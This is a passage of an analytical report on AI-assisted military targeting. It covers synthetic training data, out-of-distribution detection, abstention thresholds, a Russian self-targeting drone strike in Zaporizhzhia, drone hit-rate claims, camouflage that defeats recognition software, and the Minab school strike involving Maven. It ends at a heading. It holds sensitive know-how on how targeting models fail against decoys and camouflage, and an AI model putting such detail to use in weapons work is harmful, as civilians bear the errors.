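Developers can also make training images with computer graphics or by altering real pictures. Defense One reported in 2021 that military researchers increasingly relied on such *synthetic data*. A simulation can show a launcher from every angle, in any weather and in groups of any size, with correct labels at no extra cost. This approach is well suited to problems like the Air Force failure, where the developers could easily have known that missiles look different from above but lacked the pictures to train on.

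Simulation is less useful for conditions that nobody anticipates, because someone has to add each condition to it. A model may also learn quirks of the graphics, such as edges that are sharper than a real sensor would record. If developers then test it on simulated images with the same quirks, it will score well and still fail in the field. They therefore need to test it on real images, which they lack.

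A third source of variety is a large vision model already trained on many millions of ordinary photographs, which developers adapt to military objects with a much smaller set of labelled images. Because the photographs show things from many angles and against many backgrounds, the model's features should depend less on any one view. But ordinary photographs seldom show camouflaged launchers from above or through a heat sensor. If many armies' systems start from the same model, they may also share its faults, just as Waymo's cars had the same faults as one another.

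The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show how well either remedy works on military targets. When Maven's team offered its ship-recognition models to makers of naval drones, some replied that their own computer vision was good enough. Manson understood that these companies had trained their models on far less data about Chinese ships. She also told Bateman that target recognition on such drones had not been successful, partly because it was difficult to fit the models to many different drones. No published test compares the two kinds of model on the same images, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were right.

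### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot cover every condition, they can try to make the system recognise when it has left the covered ones. The simplest detector rejects images with low softmax confidence, but it would accept all three images in the table of launcher scores. A better one uses the overall size of the scores, which softmax discards. One common measure adds up the exponentials of the scores and takes the logarithm:

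*S* = ln[exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

*S* is 4.1 for the familiar side view and 1.1 for the weak match, so a detector that rejects anything below 3 would accept the first and correctly reject the second. But *S* is 8.0 for the third image, an unfamiliar scene. The detector would treat it as more familiar than the side view because the learned features are so strong in it. A good decoy causes the same problem because its maker designed it to look like the real target.

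*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) examines whether a detector that learns only from familiar data can, given enough of it, approach the best possible performance whatever unfamiliar data it later meets. The paper proves that in several settings no detector can.

Some assumption about the unfamiliar data is necessary, because the best detector can differ between two wars even when the training images of real launchers are identical. Suppose that in the first war, seven of every ten objects that look like launchers are perfect decoys. The best detector rejects everything that looks like a launcher and is wrong about the 30% that are real. In the second war, there are no decoys and the only unfamiliar objects are tractors. The best detector accepts everything that looks like a launcher, rejects the tractors, and makes no errors.

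The training images are the same in both wars, so any learning method must treat objects that look like launchers the same way in both. If it accepts them, it will be wrong 70% of the time in the first war, when an error rate of 30% was possible. If it rejects them, it will reject every real launcher in the second. A mixture of the two rules does worse than necessary in at least one of the wars. Another million pictures of real launchers would not help, because they would not show which war is coming.

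Such detectors can still be useful despite the theorems. Fang and colleagues note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for several existing methods. For example, detection can be much easier if unfamiliar objects always look clearly different from familiar ones. A civilian developer may reasonably assume they do, but a military developer has less reason to, because an enemy benefits from making unfamiliar objects look familiar.

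*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, finds a similar gap in testing. Engineers in civilian fields such as car manufacturing have developed methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and making it more robust. The paper says the open question is what they must add or test before the methods can be trusted against an enemy. It proposes an open benchmark for robustness, but not until 2027 to 2029.

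### Abstaining when unsure

A detector is useful only if there is a sensible way to handle the images it rejects. The model can abstain and refer the image to an analyst, who may have other information. Suppose a wrong identification does 20 times as much harm as the delay and effort of a referral. The model should then answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in 20, which means a confidence above 95%.

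This rule works only if the model's confidence scores are calibrated. If most of the Air Force program's scores were close to 90%, a threshold of 80% would have let through nearly all its wrong answers, and a threshold of 95% would have blocked nearly all its answers, right or wrong. Developers therefore have to set the threshold with images from the conditions in which the model will work, but they often lack such images.

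Abstaining also creates work for analysts. Whitworth said that the NGA receives millions of detections a day. If a model referred a tenth of even one million to analysts, checking them at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours. Snow or a new kind of camouflage could make the model unsure about almost everything at once, much as Waymo's remote staff got more questions than they could answer because of the San Francisco power cut. The analysts would then have to hurry through the hardest images or leave many of them unchecked.

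A model can sometimes give a less specific answer, such as reporting a ship when it cannot tell a destroyer from a tanker. Manson told Bateman that US planners might accept this in a war with China, in an area of sea they believed civilian ships had left. The model would only have to detect that something was there. But the planners would be relying on their belief about who was in the area, and a civilian ship that had stayed, or a US ship, would look like a target.

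## Drones that choose their own targets: Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drone's software had probably selected its target, whereas Project Maven's software marks objects for people to check. On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation of the strike, based largely on what Ukrainian officials and specialists found in the wreckage.

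### Holding a target and choosing one

In *last-stage guidance*, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator picks a target on a video feed and software flies the drone into it. A *self-targeting* drone flies to an area and attacks an object that its software matches to a type it has learned to recognise.

Armies adopted last-stage guidance mainly because of jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with transmitters that jam a drone's radio link within 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews. A pilot who locks on to a target from farther away no longer needs the link. With a module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target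 while another flies the drone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the company's own drone flies the last 500 metres this way.

Software also reacts faster than a remote pilot. CSIS puts the signal delay at two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres. A pilot who aims at where the truck appears on the screen will therefore miss it.

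A person is in the loop while choosing the target, but may be unable to stop the attack afterwards. At 100 km/h a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can't call off the attack. With a self-targeting drone that has no link, people are *out of the loop* after launch, because nobody can intervene and the operator doesn't know exactly what the drone will hit or when.

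The two kinds of drone can share an airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart without people. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer for Ukraine's National Guard similarly said that drones could already track a target and guide themselves in the last stage, but were not yet fully independent.

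### The strike of 6 July

The fullest account in English outside the Times is Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line, and none transmitted a radio signal. One missed the station and exploded against the wall of a block of flats, near where people had taken shelter. Three people died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

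Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the investigation and lists the evidence that the drone was autonomous. This evidence supports some parts of the account much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No operator steered the drone | It had no antenna for contact with an operator, and the group sent no radio signals | Independent examination of the wreckage |
| It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs from $249 | Ukrainian officials say so, and reporters photographed one in each of two other drones | Published pictures of this drone's wreckage |
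| Its software chose the object to attack | Ukrainian specialists say the code showed which types of object it could recognise and attack | The code, and any record of the flight |
| It was attacking propane tanks | The software could recognise them, and the destination was a petrol station | Any record of what the software selected |

The missing antenna rules out a remote pilot but does not prove that the software chose a target. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, the drone could have been following a programmed route. The computer also held images of the terrain, but a drone needs those to stay on course whether or not it selects its own target. The code is the only direct evidence about target selection, and it shows what the software could do rather than what it did that day. A direct hit on a propane tank would have been good evidence that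 the software had picked the tank, whereas a drone could hit a wall before its software had picked any target.

Self-targeting is still the most likely explanation, because the Russians would have had little reason to install such software and not use it. But the findings about the code come from one side in the war, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed them. Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. According to Rzeczpospolita, she added that this was true only if the findings hold up.

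### What people decided and what the software did

People chose a petrol station in a city as the destination and sent a drone carrying explosives there with no means of calling it back. Software probably chose the object to strike there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, but nobody has explained why it hit the building. The drone may have misjudged its position, picked the wrong object or turned too late, or wind or damage may have pushed it off course.

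If the petrol station was the target, hitting the building was a machine error, whatever the cause. But civilians would have been in danger without that error, because an explosion at the propane tanks could have killed people at the station instead. Better recognition software would have made the attack more accurate without making it safe for civilians. It is also hard to call the launch an operator error if the Russians meant to hit a petrol station. Local authorities told the Times that petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks were among the targets in the Zaporizhzhia area. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing such drones there since May.

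The strike is also weak evidence of how well the software recognises objects, since a piloted drone can hit a wall too. However, a pilot with a working video link might have seen the people sheltering by the building and steered away.

Ukraine is testing self-targeting drones as well. According to Digital Trends, it has used them against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, and its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the tests had killed no civilians. If those drones also fly without a radio link, Ukraine would find that claim hard to verify, because they would send back no pictures of what they hit. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone that makes an error while flying 200 kilometres on its own could become a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

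### Hit rates of piloted and guided drones

CSIS reports that machine guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It says several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but it does not describe any measurement. Others have since repeated the claim as fact, including The Decoder in *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

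Other estimates are less favourable to the machine. Hunder's 2024 Reuters report, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*, quotes a Ukrainian official who said jamming had reduced most units' hit rate to 30–50%. *Forbes*, a Euromaidan Press summary of a report in that magazine, quotes a National Guard drone commander known as Michael. His unit had tried the guidance software a couple of times, with inconclusive results, and he thought a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could match the 80% that developers claimed.

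| Origin of the figures | Piloted drones | Machine-guided drones | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, main claim | 10–20% | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees |
| Front-line operators, in CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled operators | none given | Interviews |
| Ukrainian official, in Hunder | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% | Official's statement for piloted drones, prediction for guided ones |
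| Michael, in Euromaidan Press | about 80% for a skilled, well-equipped pilot | inconclusive | Experience and a few tests |
| The Fourth Law, in Hindustan Times | none given | 2 to 5 times the unguided rate | Seller's claim |

The benefit of guidance depends heavily on the skill of the operator it replaces. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its figures for highly skilled operators imply an improvement of only 1.4 to 2.7 times.

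The figures may also measure different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 get close enough to lock on to a target, and 30 hit. The hit rate is 30% of launches but 75% of lock-ons. Comparing all launches of piloted drones with only the guided drones that locked on would greatly exaggerate the benefit of guidance. Commanders may also give guided drones to their better crews or use them against easier targets. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds against the same targets under the same jamming.

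Guidance very probably helps when jamming is the main cause of failure, since a drone that has locked on no longer needs the signal. CSIS adds that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly fit its hit rates, because a 12% chance of success means about eight attempts per hit, but they come from the same research, so they aren't an independent check.

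Even a large improvement in hit rate may not justify the price of AI guidance. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Ukraine's AI Drones Aren't a Breakthrough Yet*, a Ukrainian soldier called Dmytro says he would rather have three standard drones than one with AI. If each standard drone has a 15% chance of hitting, three have a 39% chance of at least one hit, well below the 75% claimed for one guided drone. If each has a 40% chance, the combined chance is 78%, so Dmytro's preference makes sense only for a good crew. These figures assume that the three attempts are independent, but a single jammer could stop them all. Price has since become less of an obstacle if The Fourth Law is right that its module adds only 10–20% to the cost of a drone.

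These hit rates do not apply to self-targeting drones, because they measure only last-stage guidance, which begins after an operator has found and chosen the target. Suppose that self-targeting software picks the right object 60% of the time, always attacks something, and hits 75% of what it attacks. It would hit the right object in 45% of attacks, hit the wrong one in 30%, and miss in 25%. A piloted drone that loses its signal usually crashes, so even at the same hit rate the self-targeting drone could do much more unintended harm. Neither side appears to have published actual values for these rates.

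### Ukraine's tests of September 2026

In September Ukraine tested last-stage drone guidance from seven companies under a single scenario, described in the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company needed two hits in up to three attempts to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

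If a system hits with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, it passes with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

A system that hits only half the time therefore has an even chance of passing. If all seven systems were equally good, six passes would suggest a hit rate of about 76%, but the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 96%. The result is compatible with both the 70–80% in CSIS's report and a much lower rate. The ministry does not mention jamming, camouflage or decoys, any of which could make the task harder.

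The ministry also says that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of the year. Ukraine could have achieved this by using ten times as many guided drones, even if they hit their targets no more often.

Better record-keeping may account for some of the increase. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports that monthly entries in a military database rose more than ninefold over the same period, from about 196,000. These entries also cover reconnaissance and supply missions, and it is unclear whether the ministry used this database to count AI-guided strikes. If it did, those strikes grew only slightly faster than the other entries.

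The ministry says a person still decides whether to strike. This is true of last-stage guidance, but it is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account of the Crimean tests, unless the ministry meant only weapons in regular use.

### Camouflage and images from the battlefield

Michael's unit found that the guidance software could lock on to a target only if it stood out clearly from its background, and soldiers told Homeland Security News Wire that AI targeting worked poorly in hills and forests. The Institute for the Study of War reviewed footage of Russia's Lancet-3 drone and saw hits on some artillery and rocket launchers, but no attacks on camouflaged targets.

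In 2026 Russian forces began painting trucks with black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse Ukraine's recognition software. The stripes make a truck easier for a person to see, but the software may never have been trained on images of striped trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL (*Zebra Trucks*) that retraining would take thousands of new images, and that the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck painted with swirls has already appeared.

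Developers could instead make the model less sensitive to colour and pattern, so that it recognises a truck in any paint. But Ukraine attacks these trucks on roads that civilians also use, and such a model would be more likely to mark a civilian truck as military. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, similarly says that a model trained to find military buses should not generalise to school buses. A person who approves each target can correct some of these mistakes, because striped paint fools software more than people. CSIS claims that software can also detect targets despite camouflage that fools the human eye, but it gives no measured rate for this.

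Ukraine's defence ministry has been collecting battlefield images since 2022. A team called Avengers first trained its models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles passed these cameras, so the team turned to drone footage, which showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes. It wrote common rules for labelling the images, covering details such as resolution and season. It also keeps a separate test collection, so that models aren't tested on images too similar to their training data. This collection includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage or anti-drone nets, and hidden in bushes. Approved companies can train their models on a selection of images that matches their drones' cameras and altitude.

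Other developers gather their own images. Clarity, a Ukrainian program that searches reconnaissance photographs for enemy equipment, was trained on 100,000 images from open sources, particularly YouTube, according to *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine* (Miroshnychenko, 2025). A person still writes the final report, but the company says the program can process the 1,500 to 2,000 photographs from one flight in 20 to 30 minutes, instead of up to six hours by hand.

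Battlefield images show vehicles that somebody noticed, a bias that labelling rules cannot remove. Nobody can label a tank hidden so well that every pilot and analyst missed it. The best-hidden targets are missing from both the training and test images, so a model's measured accuracy will probably be too high.

Much less is known about Russia's training data. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the software in the Zaporizhzhia drones had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Simulation would suit propane tanks, because they have simple, standard shapes and petrol stations have no reason to camouflage them. A cheap recognition program may therefore find a civilian fuel tank more easily than a hidden gun. But Russian engineers would learn little from each attack, because a drone that explodes without transmitting video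 leaves them no new images for retraining.

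## The Minab school strike, 2026: outdated intelligence and misplaced reliance on software

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The missiles hit the building that planners had chosen, unlike the drone at Zaporizhzhia, which had apparently missed its target, a petrol station. The planners used a military database that still listed the school as a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces.

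The fullest account is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, and the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms what they said.

Weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The death toll is less certain. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gave a reported figure of 168 in March, and Iranian officials have put the toll at 175.

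### From military compound to school

The school stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and was walled off from the base. Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

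One US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database kept the old label, which had been accurate until the site changed.

The Free Press Journal, citing The New York Times, says that the planners used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised them. Newer images would have fixed the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

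### How the old label became a target

Project Maven began with image recognition for drone video. According to Airwars, US Central Command (Centcom) first said publicly in February 2024 that this software had helped identify targets for particular strikes, in Iraq and Syria. Palantir's Maven Smart System is now a much broader planning tool that combines more than 150 data inputs, and staff use it to manage operations from targeting to command. Maven's modest accuracy at recognising objects has no known connection with the Minab strike, because the site already had a label in the database.

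The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The officials did not explain how much of that recommendation came from software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but it is not publicly known whether the school was among them.

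In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of the targets in advance, so that rate does not show how long anyone spent on each one. But the officials said the order for such a large attack had left less time to finalise targets.

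The United States chose the date of the attack, so the enemy did not force it to rush. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack without time to plan. The crew of the *Vincennes* had seven minutes after the airliner took off, whereas the school had been visible from space for years.

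The military calls the steps from identifying a target to striking it the *kill chain*. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part, but their reviews are less likely to catch a mistake if they all depend on the same information. Suppose four reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a wrong label. If they work independently, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. That figure could be close to 50% if they all rely on the same database entry and the same old image, because they will tend to miss it together. Similarly, the Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado did not get an independent check by querying a dead transponder a second time.

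The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists could have provided a more independent check, because they map the homes, schools and people around a target. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning.

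The cuts would have made a full review difficult in any case. If checking a target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours. Ten people could finish in a little over a week, but one person would need about three months. That person could still have started with the targets whose information was oldest.

It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error at Minab. The Pentagon launched the wider programme in 2022 and ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Their claim covers many operations, so it is weak evidence about this strike.

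### The check that staff expected from Maven

According to the officials, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that neither the quality of the data nor the job of spotting gaps in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

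This was automation bias in the form of an omission, because staff treated the lack of a warning as reassurance. Tesla's cars had a detector for poor visibility, even if it sometimes failed. Maven apparently lacked the function these staff expected, so the lack of a warning was not evidence that a label was still correct.

The absence of a warning could lead staff to underestimate the risk of an outdated label. Suppose 1% of target labels are out of date, and staff believe Maven catches 80% of those without any false alarms. They would think a target without a warning had about a 0.2% chance of having an outdated label. If Maven has no such function, the chance is still 1%. On a list of 1,000 targets, staff would expect about two undetected errors when there were ten.

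The expectation had some basis, because software can easily compare an image's date with today's and warn that a record is old. Detecting a contradiction is harder because the software needs access to both records. If Maven could not reach the system that held the 2019 note, it could have warned that the evidence was old, but it could not have detected a conflict with the note.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said that it looks for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people missed, and that it had already caught some anomalies. Palantir could probably have built something like it earlier, though that does not mean it had agreed to. Nobody has published how many stale labels the new function misses. Staff now have more reason to trust a target that Maven does not flag, so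 they may be even less likely to check a stale label that the function misses.

If Maven recommended the school, that was a machine error, even if Palantir is right that its software worked as designed. The more important failures came earlier, when people kept the analyst's note separate from the targeting database and apparently made no one responsible for checking the age of each label before a strike.

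CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential Iranian targets for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, some commanders already had the kind of warning that their staff expected from Maven, and a new flagging function would do little to fix that. Both accounts could be true of different people at Centcom, but they point to different remedies.

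### People, software and the duty to verify

Some commentators reject the idea that AI was to blame. An essay reposted by the Palestina Komitee, a Dutch campaign group, blames the people who left the database out of date and those who built a targeting system fast enough to make that mistake deadly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026), a former civilian-protection adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff emphasizes leadership. The adviser argues that Hegseth changed what military lawyers, analysts and commanders thought their superiors wanted when he weakened safeguards and dismissed "stupid rules of engagement".

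The officials from the Pentagon inquiry listed overreliance on AI as a cause, alongside old intelligence, haste and the staff cuts. This is compatible with blaming people, since relying too much on a tool is a human error. Without Maven, the same staff might have checked the site more carefully, because preparing the list by hand would have taken longer and somebody might have opened a recent image. But the label had been wrong for about nine years, and planners working by hand could have copied it too.

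The evidence that the label was outdated is stronger than the evidence that staff relied too heavily on Maven, because anyone can inspect the commercial satellite images, while only unnamed officials have described what "some" staff expected of Maven. Nobody has said publicly how many staff expected this, or whether any of them handled the Minab target.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, examined whether the United States had done enough to verify the target and reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission considered the verification failure worse than negligence because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

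The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which could suggest that the planners knew it was a school. In its narrower legal finding, the mission accused the United States of an indiscriminate attack, for which recklessness about the building's use was enough.

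The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but Bloomberg's account attributes the choice of target to the old label and does not mention a commander. If there was such intelligence, the planners had something more recent than the label, and Maven's failure to flag an old record would explain less of the error. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

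The Pentagon's report could resolve some of these differences. A general from outside Centcom led the investigation, and its findings went to Centcom in April. An official told CNN that the report had been delayed since then by the need to examine mistakes going back years. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House and Senate had both drafted provisions to force its release. The causes had still not been officially stated on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Atlantic.

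The public record also doesn't show how often such errors happened. In May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that he had one active civilian-casualty investigation among more than 13,600 strikes. That ratio counts only investigations, so it can't be used as an error rate. The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare* notes that Centcom had not investigated press reports of damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities.

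### Kabul, 2021

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how people can misidentify a target after watching it for hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport. A strike cell in Qatar followed a white Toyota because its members believed the driver was planning another attack. Mahshie (2021) reports in *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* that the cell made a series of assumptions over eight hours. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying water containers, which the cell mistook for explosives, according to Common Dreams. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

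Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Pentagon, found poor communication and warned of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. The coordinator on the *Vincennes* had made much the same mistake. In TRT World's *Pentagon absolves itself of misconduct after drone strike in Afghanistan*, Said says that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the strike, but only to someone looking for one. The Pentagon disciplined no one.

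| | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main information | Surveillance of a moving car | Database label and old images |
| Mistake | Misread an aid worker's movements and cargo | Treated a school as a military site |
| Evidence that staff missed | Child on the video | Walls, play markings and the 2019 note |
| Time pressure | Fear of an imminent attack | Deadline for a planned assault |
| Preparation | Eight hours on one car | Minutes for much of the work on a long list |

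Software changed the scale of the work. In Kabul, a team could concentrate on a single car, whereas at Centcom a small staff prepared more than 1,000 targets, and some of them thought Maven was checking the data. But in both cases people began with a belief about the target, interpreted the evidence to fit it or ignored the evidence, and approved the strike. Kabul shows that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions even without AI, and witnesses told Congress in September that it may not be enough when decisions are AI-enabled (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

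The two mistakes need different corrections. More time and video did not save Ahmadi, because the analysts interpreted what they saw to fit their suspicion. They needed somebody to argue that he might be innocent. At Minab, a recent photograph and a few minutes' review by somebody who could recognize a school playground might have been enough to catch the mistake.

Said had warned against drawing wider conclusions from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique" and said was made under great time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected that his own account raised doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Minab gives that objection some support, since the planners there faced no imminent attack and still misidentified their target.

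Said and the UN mission also judged the two strikes by different standards. Said asked whether the cell's conclusion was reasonable given the information it had, and found that it was, while the mission asked whether US forces had done everything feasible to get better information. A Centcom planner who saw only the old label might pass Said's test, but the United States as a whole could still fail the mission's. After Said's review, Ahmadi's employer, Steven Kwon, asked how there could be a mistake if no one had acted wrongly. At Minab, part of the answer may be that the people who relied on the record were not the ones who could have corrected it.

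The Kabul strike had led the Biden administration to build up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help one person search for schools near 1,000 targets, but one that searched the same outdated records would also have missed the school at Minab.

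## How the errors of operators and machines differ, and how they combine

| Case | Outside the envelope | Machine error | Operator error | Design error | Could anyone have stepped in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | An airliner approaching a ship in combat | None established | Reported a climbing airliner as a descending fighter | No display of climb or descent; an identification query that stayed behind at the airport | Yes, the correct altitude was on the console next to the captain |
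| Patriot, 2003 | Thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile | Classified a Tornado as a missile; reported a missile that did not exist | Accepted the classification, with little means of checking it; set off a launch by mistake | Broad missile criteria; drills that taught trust; a standby rule that turned an order to prepare into a launch | Barely, with a minute or less and no independent data |
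| Air France 447, 2009 | Ice crystals blocking several speed sensors at once | Wrong speed readings; a stall warning that stopped during the stall | Kept pulling the nose up | No practice in hand flying at high altitude | Yes, for the first minute or so |
| Tempe, 2018, and Key Largo, 2019 | A pedestrian away from a crossing; a county road instead of a motorway | Did not predict the pedestrian's path; drove through a T-junction | Watched a phone; reached for a phone | Factory braking switched off and only one operator; no limit on where drivers could use Autopilot | Yes, an attentive driver |
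| Cruise taxi, 2023 | A pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another car | Pulled over and dragged her | None, since nobody was driving | A car that could move off before it had located the pedestrian | No |
| Air Force image test, reported 2021 | Several missiles, seen from above by a different sensor | Right 25% of the time, with 90% confidence | None, since it was a test | Training images from too few angles | Yes, before any attack |
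| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Not established | Probably hit a block of flats instead of a petrol station | Unclear, since the launch crew chose a civilian site | No way to recall the drone | No, after launch |
| Minab, 2026 | A military site that had become a school | May have recommended the school as a target | Did not check the site | A record of the changes kept apart from the targeting database | Yes, at any time before launch |

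Every case includes a design error, but several have no clear operator error, and the *Vincennes* has no established machine error. This is partly due to how "design error" is defined, since an investigator who looks back far enough can nearly always find an earlier choice to criticise. The table therefore does not prove that design errors mattered most.

In most cases, somebody already knew about the condition that caused the failure. Airliners crossed the Gulf every day, Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians in the road, Air France was about to replace its speed sensors, and an analyst had recorded the changes at Minab. But this knowledge had not reached the software, the training or the people on duty. The Cruise crash is the best example of a situation that engineers may not have imagined.

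Having more time did not reliably help. The operator at Tempe had a fifth of a second after the alert, while the planners of the Minab strike had years in which they could have looked at the site. More time helps only if people also have independent evidence and a reason to look at it.

The cases cannot show how often operators correct machines' errors, because investigators write reports about shootdowns and crashes, but when an operator rejects a false track, there is usually nothing to investigate.

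### How the two kinds of error differ

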